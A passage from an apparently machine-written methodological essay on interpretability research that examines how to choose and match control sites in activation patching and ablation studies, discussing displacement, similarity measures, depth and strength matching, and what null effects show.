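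Distances between comparable pairs are another useful baseline. Scott and colleagues measured cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine, between activations for the same word in different sentences. In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the median distance was 0.546 for words with two meanings, such as "bank" (of a river or for deposits), and 0.223 for words that had only changed places, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". A distance of 0.2 would therefore be unremarkable in those layers.

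### How far a patch moves the control

In a patching experiment, the similarity between donor and recipient at the control has a direct mechanical consequence, because the patch replaces one activation with the other. Let a be the recipient's activation and b the donor's. The displacement is the length of b − a:

‖b − a‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 a·b

If both activations have length r and their cosine is c, then a·b = r²c, so

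displacement = √(2r² − 2r²c) = r√(2(1 − c))

For activations of length 100, this gives:

| Cosine of donor and recipient | Displacement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0 | 141 |

At a cosine similarity of 0.99, the patch barely changes the activation, so a null effect is almost guaranteed. At 0.5, the patch moves the activation by a distance equal to the activation's norm, so a null effect is much more informative. In this sense, low similarity makes a position a better control.

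The formula assumes equal norms. If the activations have lengths 100 and 150 and a cosine of 0.99, the displacement is 53, compared with 14 if both had length 100. Researchers should report the displacement, not just the cosine. Centring doesn't change the displacement, because the average cancels when they subtract one activation from the other.

At positions before the prompts first differ, such as "The" in the Paris example, the displacement is zero. For example, Scott and colleagues illustrate their patching prompts with "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". The activation at "bank" is identical in the two sentences, so patching it would have no effect. They report large effects, so presumably they patched a later position in such pairs, or most of their pairs put the context before the ambiguous word.

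A patch that is guaranteed to have no effect is still useful for checking code. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a study of when models act on what they have inferred about a conversation partner's expertise, includes patches of this kind, from a conversation into itself.

If the prompts differ only in the landmark, though, any difference between the runs at "is" must come from the landmark. A large displacement there shows that "is" carries some information about the landmark, possibly including its location. Researchers therefore often have the least reason to expect a null effect at the positions where it would be most informative.

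One solution is to make the prompts also differ in something irrelevant. The donor could be "Today Anna said the Eiffel Tower is in" and the recipient "Today Peter said the Colosseum is in". The activation at the name differs between the runs, but the name comes before the landmark, so with causal masking it can't contain information about the location. Patching the name can therefore produce a large displacement without moving any relevant information. Another option is to replace the activation with a random vector, as *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) does. This lets the researcher choose the displacement, but she learns only whether disrupting the site matters, not whether the donor's information does.

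Displacement alone doesn't determine the size of the effect either. Scott and colleagues patched activations between the two meanings of a word and counted how many of the model's top ten predictions then matched the donor's. They chose prompts where the two runs shared less than 40% of these predictions to begin with, so an overlap of about 30% means that the patch did little. In the table, the displacement comes from the formula above, assuming equal norms:

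| Model | Layers | Cosine distance | Displacement, as a share of the norm | Overlap with the donor's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Early | 0.069 | 37% | 34% |
| GPT-2 small | Middle | 0.215 | 66% | 77–79% |
| GPT-2 small | Late | 0.167 | 58% | 96–97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Early | 0.48 | 98% | 28–34% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Middle | 0.55 | 105% | 73–78% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Late | 0.48 | 98% | 95–96% |
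| Qwen2.5-32B | Early | 0.38 | 87% | 23–24% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Middle | 0.63 | 112% | 66–69% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Late | 0.42 | 92% | 95% |

In Llama, the early and late layers had the same cosine distance, but patching did almost nothing in the early layers and almost completely changed the predictions in the late ones. The comparison is rough because the researchers measured the distances on different sentences from the ones they patched. The late effect may also be partly automatic. If they read the predictions at the patched position, a late patch leaves the model few layers in which to undo it. In the extreme case, the patch acts at the same layer that the researchers read. *Encoded Early, Used Late* treats this case as a trivial check that should give an effect near 1 whatever the content. Distances are therefore easiest to compare within a layer.

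### The layer 1 control in *Represented but Ignored*

*Represented but Ignored* illustrates the problem. The donor state at the answer position came from a recording with the opposite tone, such as angry instead of neutral. In Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4, patches at the main site moved the log-odds of the answer by 0.47 to 3.38, always in the predicted direction. At layer 1, the shifts were near zero, with confidence intervals that typically extended no more than 0.02 either way.

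But the donor and recipient activations may not have differed enough at layer 1 for this control to be informative. The paper reports norms only for the main site and no displacement for the control. The difference was probably small, because both runs used the same question and prompt format and so had the same token at the answer position. The residual stream there starts from the same vector in both runs, and only the first layer or two of attention could have added anything from the recordings. If the two states had length 100 and a cosine of 0.999, for example, the patch would have moved the state by only 4.5. The output could then have stayed the same even if it were quite sensitive to larger changes at layer 1.

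However, a high cosine doesn't guarantee a null effect, because a small displacement in the right direction can evidently have a large effect late in the network. At the main site, the difference between the average states for the two tones was 8% to 19% of the typical norm. By the displacement formula, this corresponds to a cosine of roughly 0.98 to 0.997 between the averages. Yet adding that difference to the state raised the log-odds by about 0.5 to 2.0.

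The two sites are also at opposite ends of the network. After a patch at layer 26 of Qwen's 28 layers, the model does little more computation before it answers, so the output should move towards the donor's answer almost automatically. After a patch at layer 1, the answer position can still attend to the recipient's recording at earlier positions through nearly all the layers. A large effect at layer 26 and a null effect at layer 1 would therefore be unsurprising even if the main site had no special role.

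The paper also patches all positions at the main layer, and takes the inconsistent results as further evidence that the effect is specific to the answer position. But if the donor and recipient have the same number of tokens, replacing every state in a layer reproduces the donor's output. The average shifts in the two directions should then be equal and opposite. For Phi-4 on questions and statements, they were +3.19 and +1.65. The recordings probably differed in length, so their positions didn't line up, and we can learn little about the answer position from the inconsistency.

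A simple follow-up would be to measure the displacement at layer 1 and repeat the control with a random vector that moves the state by the same fraction of its norm as the main patch does. If this changed the answers, the original control probably had no effect because its patch was too small.

### A site that fits a reference structure poorly

Researchers sometimes use RSA to find the layer whose activations best match a theory. The best evidence against treating that layer as the target and a layer with a poor fit as the control comes from a single-author preprint, *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026). Cacioli tested whether language models arrange numbers on a logarithmic scale, the scale implied by Weber's law. The law states that the smallest noticeable difference between two quantities is proportional to their size.

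Cacioli gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B sentences that each contained one of 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000, and averaged the activations for each number over five sentences. Cacioli then used RSA to compare the 325 pairwise distances between these averages with the differences between the numbers' logarithms. In Llama's best-fitting layers, the correlation was 0.93 to 0.96.

To test whether the models use this structure, Cacioli found a direction in the activations that predicts the logarithm of a number. While the model decided which of two quantities was larger, Cacioli moved its activations along this direction and recorded the change in the probability of its answer. Ten random directions served as controls. The specificity ratio is the average change for the magnitude direction divided by the average change for the random directions:

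| Model and layer | Fit to the logarithmic scale | Average change in probability | Specificity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | Modest | 0.028 | 4.07 |
| Llama, layer 23 | Peak | 0.001 or 0.011 | 1.22 |
| Mistral, layer 13 | Below peak | 0.011 | 2.85 |
| Mistral, layer 22 | Peak | 0.001 | 2.29 |

A researcher who assumed that a layer with poor fit was irrelevant might have picked layer 5 of Llama as the control for layer 23. She would then have found a larger effect at layer 5 than at layer 23.

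However, the specificity ratio compares directions within a layer and doesn't test site specificity. For layer 23 of Llama, the preprint gives a change of 0.001 in a table but 0.011 in the text. The text also gives 0.009 for random directions, which fits the ratio of 1.22. If the text is right, random directions had a slightly larger effect at layer 23 than at layer 5, where the average was 0.007. Layer 23 would then be sensitive to disturbance in general, not inert. In Mistral, the two ratios are too close to show much contrast.

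The layer comparison was also exploratory. In the preregistered test, both models answered more than 97% of the questions correctly, which left the intervention little room to change anything. With 26 numbers and 4,096 dimensions, the predictor fits perfectly at every layer, so many other directions would have fitted just as well. Cacioli did find that the main axis of variation correlated strongly with the logarithm of the numbers. I'm wary of treating the ratio of 4.07 as precise, but given this result, poor fit is not a safe reason to expect a null effect.

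A good fit doesn't show that a model uses a site either. The fit was as strong for durations and distances as for numbers, but both models compared durations and distances at chance, with 47% to 50% correct. Those questions mixed units, such as days and years, so the models may have failed at conversion rather than comparison. Similarly, *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compared sparse autoencoder features that had causal effects with controls of similar magnitude, and found practically no difference in how their decoder vectors were arranged relative to the others. But the number of features that counted as causal depended heavily on the threshold, and the study failed its preregistered check on this.

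Yang and colleagues picked heads by their causal scores before using RSA to examine the similarity structure of the heads' outputs. This order is safer because a misleading similarity score could affect their description of the heads, but not their choice of targets and controls.

### Why similarity scores favour some features

RSA and CKA mostly reflect whatever accounts for the most variance in the activations, which needn't be what matters for the behaviour. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) showed this with networks trained to compute several features at once. In one experiment, a small network with 32 binary inputs had to report an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. It learned both perfectly, and each determined exactly one output.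 But the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the two main axes of variation barely reflected the hard one.

Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Lampinen and colleagues also found that features learned earlier tend to take up more variance. These biases can shift or reverse with the architecture and task, so researchers have no standard correction to apply.

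A small calculation shows how badly this can mislead someone choosing a control. In its linear form, CKA is

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where K and L contain the dot products between all pairs of centred activations at the two sites, and ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Suppose each site carries two uncorrelated features along separate directions, a prominent one with 98% of the variance and a minor one with 2%. If both sites carry the landmark's location as their minor feature but have unrelated prominent features, then

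CKA = 0.02² / (0.98² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.0004

The control looks completely unlike the target even though both hold the location. If the sites instead share the prominent feature and only the target holds the location, CKA is 0.98² / (0.98² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.9996. A researcher looking for low similarity would reject this control, even though she wants a control that lacks the location and this one does.

### How to use similarity when choosing controls

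Similarity can still help if researchers use it alongside matching and measure the displacement. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Name the comparison and the measure, for example "the cosine between donor and recipient activations at this layer and position".
2. List candidates that match the target in layer and other chosen properties. Leave out positions before the prompts first differ.
3. Centre the activations before comparing the control with the target or with a reference structure. Take the average from many prompts outside the test set. Use the original activations to calculate displacement.
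4. Set thresholds for similarity and displacement before measuring any effects.
5. Choose several controls from across the similarity range, including some that resemble the target.
6. Apply the same intervention to all of them, and report each one's similarity, displacement and effect.

*Encoded Early, Used Late* applies a similar threshold to its readings of the model, excluding the 20.1% of layer and conversation-turn combinations where the donor and recipient readings differ by less than 0.05. Researchers could likewise exclude control sites where the displacement is too small.

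For the prompts about Anna and Peter, suppose that all activations have length 100 and that the researcher accepts displacements within 25% of the target's, or from 47 to 79. The cosines are invented:

| Position | Cosine of donor and recipient | Displacement | Within the limits? | Could it hold the location? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Today" | 1 | 0 | No | No |
| The name | 0.70 | 77 | Yes | No |
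| "said" | 0.95 | 32 | No | No |
| Landmark's last token (target) | 0.80 | 63 | – | Yes |
| "is" | 0.87 | 51 | Yes | Yes |

The name is the better test of whether any disturbance of this size would change the answer. The token "is" is also worth including, because a large effect there would suggest that the model has already copied the location forward.

Using several positions matters because effects can vary a lot between them. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) found that 67.4% of the variance in the effect of ablating sparse autoencoder features was between positions where the same feature was highly active. The paper advises researchers to report which positions they used and how many they sampled per feature.

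*Copying Before Suppression* replaced the activation with a random vector of matched norm at four positions in sentences that mention the subject twice. It did this at two points in training, first when the model performed below chance and again when it had matured. None of the control positions was inert. Replacing the first mention of the subject raised the logit difference at both points, while replacing the indirect object or the word after the first mention lowered it at both. The effect changed sign only at the second mention, the target. A rule that accepts only null effects would reject all three controls, but they still support the narrower claim that the reversal is specific to the second mention.

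## What goes wrong when the control differs from the target in depth or strength?

A target can show a much larger effect than its control without having any special role if the intervention at the target acts later in the network, changes more sites or moves the activations further. The best-documented case is *Geometric Evolution Maps*, a preprint by independent researcher James Henry. In the second version, from August 2026, Henry corrected a control and withdrew the claim that rested on it.

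### The handoff layer

Henry studied how 29 language models represent 17 concepts, such as negation, deception and urgency. Each concept came with about 250 pairs of sentences, where one sentence expresses the concept and the other doesn't. At every layer, Henry averaged the activations at the last token separately for the two kinds of sentence. The line from one average to the other is the concept's direction at that layer. The separation score measures how clearly the layer distinguishes the two kinds:

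separation = distance between the two averages / typical spread within each kind

Separation rises and falls from layer to layer. Henry cut each network at the low points between the peaks, which gave an average of 2.21 segments per concept and model. The concept's direction changes a lot within a segment, with an average cosine of 0.285 between the segment's first and last layers. Henry proposed that the direction has settled by the end of the segment, so the next layer, called the handoff layer, would be the best place to use it. The deepest segment ends at the network's last layer, so that layer is also the segment's handoff layer.

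Henry ablated the concept's direction at the handoff layers by subtracting each activation's component along it, then measured how much separation remained at the model's last layer. In 341 of the 493 combinations of concept and model (69.2%), less separation remained than after the same ablation at the peaks. But a handoff layer is never shallower than the peak of its segment, so ablating there may have had a larger effect simply because fewer layers remained to undo the change.

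### One control layer against several

To rule this out, Henry applied the same kind of ablation to a control layer at about the same depth as the handoff layer for each concept and model. Ablating the handoff layer removed more separation in 361 of 382 cases (94.5%), and the average advantage was 41.9 percentage points. Taken at face value, that would be very strong evidence that the handoff layer is special.

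However, most networks had several handoff layers for a concept. The treatment ablated all of them at once, while the control ablated a single layer that matched only the shallowest:

| | Handoff layers | First control |
|---|---|---|
| Layers ablated, on average | 2.57 | 1 |
| Average depth of the ablated layers | 0.639 | 0.363 |
| Average depth of the deepest ablated layer | 0.958 | 0.363 |

Depth here is the layer's number, counting from 0, divided by the number of layers, so the last layer of a 24-layer model has a depth of 23/24, or 0.958. The treatment therefore normally reached the last layer, where Henry measured the outcome. Subtracting the difference between two averages at the layer where you measure it should be enough to remove it completely. The actual reductions were smaller, perhaps partly because ablating earlier layers changes the later activations, so the stored direction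 no longer fits them. Even so, the treatment acted almost directly on the outcome, while the control acted about a third of the way through the network.

The number of layers and their depth both differed, so this comparison doesn't show which mattered more. Another of Henry's experiments suggests that depth did. In three models, Henry ablated every combination of handoff layers for 42 cases with more than one segment. The deepest handoff layer was the most effective single layer to ablate in 40 of them. Adding layers didn't reliably increase the damage. Ablating all the handoff layers together was more effective than ablating the best single one in 13 of 16 cases in Qwen2.5-7B, but in none of the 15 cases in Pythia-6.9B or the 11 in GPT-2 XL.

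### After the correction

The corrected control pairs each handoff layer with its own control layer at nearly the same depth, so both conditions ablate the same number of layers. The handoff layers now won only 263 of 493 cases (53.3%). A test on the win rates of the 29 models gave p = 0.456, so the result is about what chance would produce. Henry also tried eight combinations of excluded models and summary statistics. One gave p = 0.037, but Henry sensibly doesn't rely on it.

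The average difference was −5.7 percentage points, which seems to favour the control even though the handoff layers won slightly more than half the cases. Two models account for this. In GPT-2 and GPT-2 medium, ablating the handoff layers often increased the separation at the last layer (for 12 and 10 of the 17 concepts), which didn't happen in any other model. The share of separation that remains can't fall below 0%, but it has no upper limit, so a few such cases can dominate an average. The average difference was −73.1 points for GPT-2 and −145.0 for GPT-2 medium. Every model contributes 17 cases, so these two models shift the overall average by

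(−73.1 − 145.0) / 29 ≈ −7.5 points

Without the models in which the ablation backfires, the average is +1.9. Henry doesn't know why it backfires in them. The win rate is less sensitive to large losses, because a loss by 145 points counts the same as a loss by one.

Henry would have preferred to take all the control layers from outside the segments, but no layer comes after the deepest segment, so the control for that segment had to be the nearest layer inside it. This affected 453 of the 493 cases. In these cases the control comes slightly before the last layer, which gives the handoff layers a small advantage in depth, but they still did not clearly beat the controls. In the other 40 cases, every control layer lay outside a segment, and the handoff layers won 16. But 17 of those 40 cases come from a single model with a fault in its stored data, so this subset adds little evidence.

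A control next to the target closely matches it in content as well as in depth. The residual stream carries much of its content from one layer to the next, so ablating the neighbouring layer may remove nearly the same information. The corrected comparison therefore gives no reason to prefer the handoff layer to its neighbours, but it does not show that all layers are equally good. The earlier advantage over the peaks may well be real, though Henry now attributes it mainly to depth.

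### Random layers and random directions

Henry also compared the handoff layers with random windows of layers of the same width as the handoff ablation, drawing 30 or 50 windows for each concept in 13 models and ablating the concept's direction as estimated in each window. The handoff layers did better in 169 of 221 cases (76.5%). They did better for a majority of concepts in ten of the models, but for only 6 of 17 concepts in each of GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, which accounted for 33 of the 52 failures.

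This result is easy to overrate because the random windows could fall anywhere after the token embedding, so many of them must have been much shallower than the handoff layers. The test is therefore evidence against the explanation that any layer would work, but any *late* layer might still work, and the corrected control had not ruled that out. Henry also estimated a new direction in each window, so a random window could do worse because of its location or because its direction was a poorer estimate.

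A third comparison kept the layer fixed and changed the direction. Ablating the concept's direction reduced separation by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. The median ratio between the two was about 2,552, but this ratio depends heavily on the model's width (the number of dimensions in its residual stream), so it may overstate how specific the effect is.

To see why, take an activation *h* in *d* dimensions and a random direction *u* of length 1. The squared components of *h* along *d* perpendicular directions add up to its squared length, and a random direction is no more likely to line up with *h* than any other. On average, therefore,

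(h · u)² = ‖h‖² / d

The same reasoning applies to the difference between the two averages, so a random ablation removes about 1/*d* of its squared length. If we use 1/*d* as a rough estimate of the effect of a random direction, then

ratio ≈ reduction from the concept's direction × d

A concept direction that removed 66.3% of the separation would get a ratio of about 340 in a model with 512 dimensions and about 3,400 in a model with 5,120. Henry's measurements follow this pattern closely, with the ratio roughly doubling when the width doubles. Henry therefore treats the ratio as purely descriptive and relies on a simpler fact: the concept's direction beat all ten random directions in every one of the 472 cases tested. (Henry had excluded the cases, mostly from GPT-2 and GPT-2 medium, where ablating the concept's direction didn't reduce separation at all.)

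But the random ablations were also much weaker interventions. With 4,096 dimensions and an activation of length 100, subtracting the component along a random direction typically moves the activation by about 100/√4,096 ≈ 1.6. If the component along the concept's direction were 20, ablating it would move the activation more than ten times as far. Henry's control does rule out that removing any one direction destroys the separation. Testing whether any equally large change would destroy it would require moving the activation by 20 in a random direction, much as Wessel did with vectors of equal length.

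### Which norm should the control match?

Even a researcher who wants to match strength has to decide how to measure it. The head from *Borrowed Geometry* that did 2.8 times or 1.2 times as much damage as its controls, depending on how they were matched, is a good example. The author, Abay Bektursun, connected a frozen layer of Gemma 4 31B to small trained components and used it to control a simulated robot that moves cubes. The target was head 28 of layer 26, which tends to attend to repeated words in English text. With the layer intact, the robot succeeded in 63.3% of 30 attempts. Ablating single heads lowered this rate as follows:

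| Heads ablated, one at a time | Average drop, in percentage points | Target's drop relative to this |
|---|---|---|
| Target: 28 | 53.3 | – |
| Original control: 5 | 16.7 | 3.2 times |
| Matched on activation norm: 5, 8, 19 | 18.9 | 2.8 times |
| Matched on how much the activation varies: 5, 8, 19 | 18.9 | 2.8 times |
| Matched on output-projection norm: 18, 22, 25 | 45.6 | 1.2 times |

The two comparisons that gave 2.8 used the same three heads, so they count as one comparison, and it includes the original control. The heads behind the ratio of 1.2 also varied widely in their effects. Heads 18 and 25 lowered the success rate by 60.0 and 56.7 points, more than the target did, so for the ratio to be 1.2, head 22 must have lowered it by only about 20. With 30 attempts, each attempt changes the success rate by 3.3 points, and the target's effect is within two attempts of that of either head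 18 or head 25.

A head's contribution to the residual stream depends on both its activation norm and its projection norm, so a control matched on only one of them can differ from the target in ablation strength. Suppose that two heads each produce a result of length 10, but the output projection halves one and doubles the other. Zeroing the heads then removes vectors of length 5 and 20 from the residual stream, so one ablation is four times as strong as the other even though the activation norms match. Matching on projection norm alone is also insufficient, because the results that go into the projection may differ in length. It would be better to match on the length of the vector that the head adds to the residual stream, which is also how far zero ablation displaces the residual stream at that layer.

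These results don't establish that projection norm explains the target's effect. In Bektursun's regression across the layer, projection norm had no clear relationship with damage (p = 0.75). The matched comparisons also come from only one trained network. When Bektursun repeated the original comparison with head 5 in five trained networks, the ratio ranged from 1.17 to 3.20, with an average of 1.82, and the network used for matching had the highest ratio. The safest conclusion is that the target is one of the more important heads in its layer. It ranked fourth of 32, and the average head lowered the success rate by 25.9 points.

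### Equal settings, unequal damage

Studies often describe the strength of an intervention by its setting, such as the share of weights set to zero. For example, in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer, in five models with about a billion parameters each. They then used another language model to check the damaged model's answers for 21 symptoms from research on aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage. Some matrices were in attention and others in the MLP, which the paper calls the feed-forward network.

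Lesioning the same percentage of weights in two matrices can do very different amounts of damage. In Llama 3.2-1B, the MLP's gate matrix has 16 times as many weights as the attention key matrix, so a 50% lesion removes about 8.4 million gate weights but only 0.5 million key weights. The number of weights removed isn't a reliable measure of strength either, but results from a larger model also suggest that equal percentages don't do equal damage. In a seven-billion-parameter model, zeroing 25% of the gate weights in several layers at once made 41% of answers fall into repetition loops. Doing the same to the key weights produced loops in 2% of answers, close to the rate in the undamaged model.

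In the smaller models, the overall amount of damage happened to be similar: 59.4% of the answers had at least one symptom after MLP lesions, compared with 56.8% after attention lesions. The symptoms themselves differed somewhat. MLP lesions led to more vague or formulaic text, for example. To check whether this was only a difference in strength, Roll and colleagues took two of the models and paired each MLP lesion with the attention lesion in the same layer that was closest in strength. They measured strength in two ways:

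- the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the lesion, which measures how far the lesion moves those probabilities
- the change in the final layer's activation at the last token

Matching lesions on KL divergence brought the typical pair within about 5% of each other on that measure, and matching on the final activation brought it within about 1%. In both cases, the paired lesions' symptom profiles still differed by a median of 28.3 percentage points, measured as a distance across all symptoms. When lesions were matched on both measures at once, the distance was 27.2 points.

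That makes a pure difference in strength a less likely explanation, but the distances are hard to interpret without knowing how far apart two equally strong *attention* lesions are. Each profile is based on only 20 prompts. If two lesions both cause a symptom in 40% of answers, their observed rates will typically differ by about 15 points by chance, assuming the prompts are independent, and differences like that across several symptoms could easily add up to a distance of 25 points. The paper's main evidence is stronger because it averages over many lesions. The average MLP and attention profiles are 3.73 points apart (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 5.66), but that comparison matches lesions by percentage of weights rather than by measured strength.

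The same ablation procedure can also be stronger in one model than in another. Henry reports that after ablating a concept's estimated direction in GPT-2, a classifier's score for detecting the concept in the activations fell from 0.995 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. In Gemma-2-2B, the score stayed at about 0.95. The 250 sentence pairs weren't enough to estimate the direction reliably, so the ablation removed almost none of the information.

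### Equal length or equal change in output?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, tested what happens when researchers define equal strength in different ways. The same problem arises with control sites, although the study didn't compare a target with any. There is usually more than one way to write an activation as a sum of features from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. For a fixed group of features, the researchers built one patch from the autoencoder's own feature activations and another from activations they had refitted. They then rescaled the second patch to match the first in strength and checked whether the two had the same effect.

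In most of the tests, the patch was meant to change a model's choice between "is" and "are". On 304 new inputs for Llama-3.1-8B, the reference patch made the donor's answer win 175 times. When the refitted patch had the same total length as the reference, it failed in 11 of those 175 cases and succeeded in one where the reference had failed. When it had the same KL divergence, it agreed with the reference on all 304 inputs. The average difference in effect was 0.181 logits with equal length and 0.021 with equal KL divergence.

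Patches of the same total length can have slightly different effects, enough to change some answers. One reason may be that total length ignores where the change happens. A patch that moves two positions by 30 and 40 has a total length of √(30² + 40²) = 50, and so does a patch that moves them by 48 and 14. If only the second position matters, the first patch is almost three times as strong. On 24 inputs about gender ("himself" or "herself"), the original patches pointed in nearly the same direction but spread their length differently over the positions. Matching the length at each position separately gave the closest agreement, with a difference of 0.012 logits, compared with 0.047 when matching KL divergence and 0.085 when matching total length. With so few inputs, this is only weak evidence that no single measure is always best.

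KL matching also performs well partly because the divergence includes the probabilities of "is" and "are", which determine the effect. Matching it therefore uses part of the result to make the results agree. Zhang and colleagues repeated the matching without these two tokens. On the Llama inputs, the average difference rose only slightly, to 0.029 logits, but on 40 gender inputs, agreement was worse than with no rescaling. They describe KL matching as a way to diagnose what disagreement remains, since a researcher can apply it only after seeing the outputs.

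Some patches can't be matched within a reasonable range. The researchers also constructed patches that had the same length as the reference at each position but pointed in a different direction. For gender, they could match the KL divergence for only 16 of 40 inputs, even when they let the patch double in length. Dropping the failures can make the remaining comparison look better than it should, because the inputs that are hardest to match may also have the largest differences. In this study they generally did. When the researchers later let the patches grow to four times their original length, the newly matched inputs had larger differences than the ones matched before.

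### What to match, and where to stop

What a control should match depends on the question. If researchers want to know whether changing the target affects the output *more* than changing other sites, they should match the interventions and compare their effects. If they want to know whether changing two sites causes different *kinds* of damage, as Roll and colleagues did, it makes sense to match the overall amount of damage first.

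For the more common question of whether the target matters more, a study should report at least the following for both target and control:

| Property | What to report |
|---|---|
| Number of sites | How many distinct sites the intervention changes at once |
| Depth | The layer of each site, including the deepest, and how many layers remain before the measurement |
| Displacement | How far each activation moves, at each position, along with the range across inputs |
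| Effect on later layers | The change in the final residual stream, as a description rather than a matching criterion |
| Coverage | The share of targets or inputs with an acceptable match, and the results for those without one |

Layer-matched draws match the target's number of sites and their depth, but not its displacement. The researcher can easily check a patch's displacement with the displacement formula, and an ablation's displacement is the length of the vector removed. If no control has a displacement similar to the target's, the researcher can measure a control's effect at several strengths and see whether it approaches the target's effect as the control's strength approaches the target's.

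The rule against matching on the effect itself also covers broader measures of the output, such as KL divergence. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2 and "Rome" 0.8, and patching the target reverses them. The KL divergence is

0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.8) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 0.83

A control patch with the same divergence must either raise the probability of "Paris" to 0.8 too or lower it to about 0.001. The researcher who scales the control until the divergences match has therefore fixed the size of its effect before measuring it. A site with no influence on the output could never reach a divergence of 0.83, so the researcher would drop it from the analysis, even though it would have been the best evidence that the target is special.

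It's harder to decide whether controls should match the target on a property that comes before the output but may be part of how the target works. For example, ablating head 28 in *Borrowed Geometry* might do a lot of damage because the head's output projection is large. If the hypothesis is that this head performs a particular function, projection norm is a rival explanation and the controls should match it. But if the model learned a large projection because the function is important, matching on it removes part of the effect under study. The ratios of 2.8 and 1.2 measure different things, so reporting both is more informative than choosing one.

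Changing the property directly might settle which account is right, although more matching can't. For example, a researcher could scale the target head's contribution down to the typical length for its layer. If performance then fell almost as much as under full ablation, performance would depend on the head writing that strongly, and the head's strength would be part of its function.

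## What does a null effect at a control site show?

Suppose a researcher has matched her control to the target in depth and displacement, and intervening on the control doesn't change the output. This rules out one explanation of the target's effect, that the intervention changes the output at every site. One clear counterexample is enough to refute that explanation.

A null effect at a control site doesn't show that the site plays no part in the behaviour, because the test may have missed a real contribution. It also doesn't show that the target is the only site that matters. In GPT-2 small, testing one target head and one control head leaves the other 142 heads untested.

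How much a null should change the researcher's mind depends on how often her test detects real contributions. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the control contributes to the behaviour, and that the test wrongly shows an effect at 5% of the sites that contribute nothing. If it detects 90% of real contributions, a null lowers her estimate to

0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 4%

If it detects only 10% of them, her estimate falls from 30% to 29%, and she has learned almost nothing. Apart from donor and recipient activations that barely differ, a test can miss a contribution for six common reasons:

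| Why the test may miss a contribution | Check |
|---|---|
| No path leads from the site to the measured output | See whether the intervention changes the state at the final position |
| The model holds the information elsewhere at that layer | Repeat the patch at every layer |
| Other components make up for the change | Change the control and the target together |
| Effects in opposite directions cancel in the average | Look at the effect on each prompt |
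| The metric has no room to move, or dilutes the effect | Use a continuous measure, taken where the effect should appear |
| The intervention missed the site | Test the code on a case where the output must change |

### No path to the output

Attention in the last layer is the final step at which one position in a transformer can affect another. If the researcher patches "is" in "The Colosseum is in" after that step, the patch can change only the model's prediction of the word after "is". She reads the prediction after "in", so the architecture guarantees a null effect, as it did for "The" at the start of the prompt.

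Something similar can happen much earlier in the network. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) studies three-digit addition by zeroing the output of attention in every layer from a chosen starting point to the end. Accuracy collapsed when the ablation started at layer 16 or before, but stayed essentially the same when it started at layer 17 or later. By then the last token apparently holds everything the model needs, so a patch at an earlier token position in layer 20 would probably have no effect, whatever that position encodes. A null isn't guaranteed, though, because attention still runs in the intact model and could carry a disruptive patch to the last token.

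To check for a path, the researcher can compare the final position's last-layer state with and without the patch. If the state is identical, the patch's effect never reached that position, and she can't conclude anything about what the control site contains. If the state has changed but the answer hasn't, the null effect is much better evidence about the site's contents.

### Information that moves between positions

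A null effect at one layer may not hold at another, because models copy information between positions as they process a prompt. Ma and Rui's workshop paper *Where's the Plan?* (2026) traced this copying with rhyming couplets. The model reads a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and a newline, then writes the second line. They patched in states from a line that ended in "fear" and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear" instead of "fright".

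In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word had a large effect in the early layers, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30. The effect of patching the newline rose at the same depth and reached 63% at layer 33 (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). A researcher who used the newline as a control for the rhyme word would have found a null effect at the newline in the early layers. A few layers after the shift, she would probably have found a larger effect at the control than at the target. The comma between the rhyme word and the newline would have been a safer control, since the effect of patching it stayed near zero at every layer.

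These numbers come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each, and the rates for individual pairs at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90%. However, Ma and Rui found the same handoff in an experiment with far more data, in which they steered the model with average differences between rhymes.

Testing every layer separately is more thorough, but replacing the control position's state at all layers at once is quicker and still covers any layer where the position might carry the information. When this was done at the newline, 67% of completions used the other rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, and at most 7% did in the 13 other models. Some completions will use the other rhyme by chance, so even 7% may not be an effect of the patch and should be compared with the rate without a patch. In some of those 13 models, including Llama-3.1-70B, simple classifiers could still read the upcoming rhyme from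 the newline. The null effect there suggests that the model doesn't use the information at that position, even though the position contains it.

The information at a position can also change with depth. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) patches each token of a question about an image. Up to layer 15, patching the word for a shape made the model answer the donor's question about its own image. Around layer 20, the patch instead transferred an intermediate result, which the paper calls a pointer, in 36.1% of cases. The effect then faded because other heads had already read the token. Patching a later colon transferred the pointer in 78.6% of cases at layer 24. From layer 30, the same patch copied the donor's answer instead. A researcher who counted only one of these outcomes would record a null effect at layers where the patch changed the answer in a different way.

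### Redundancy

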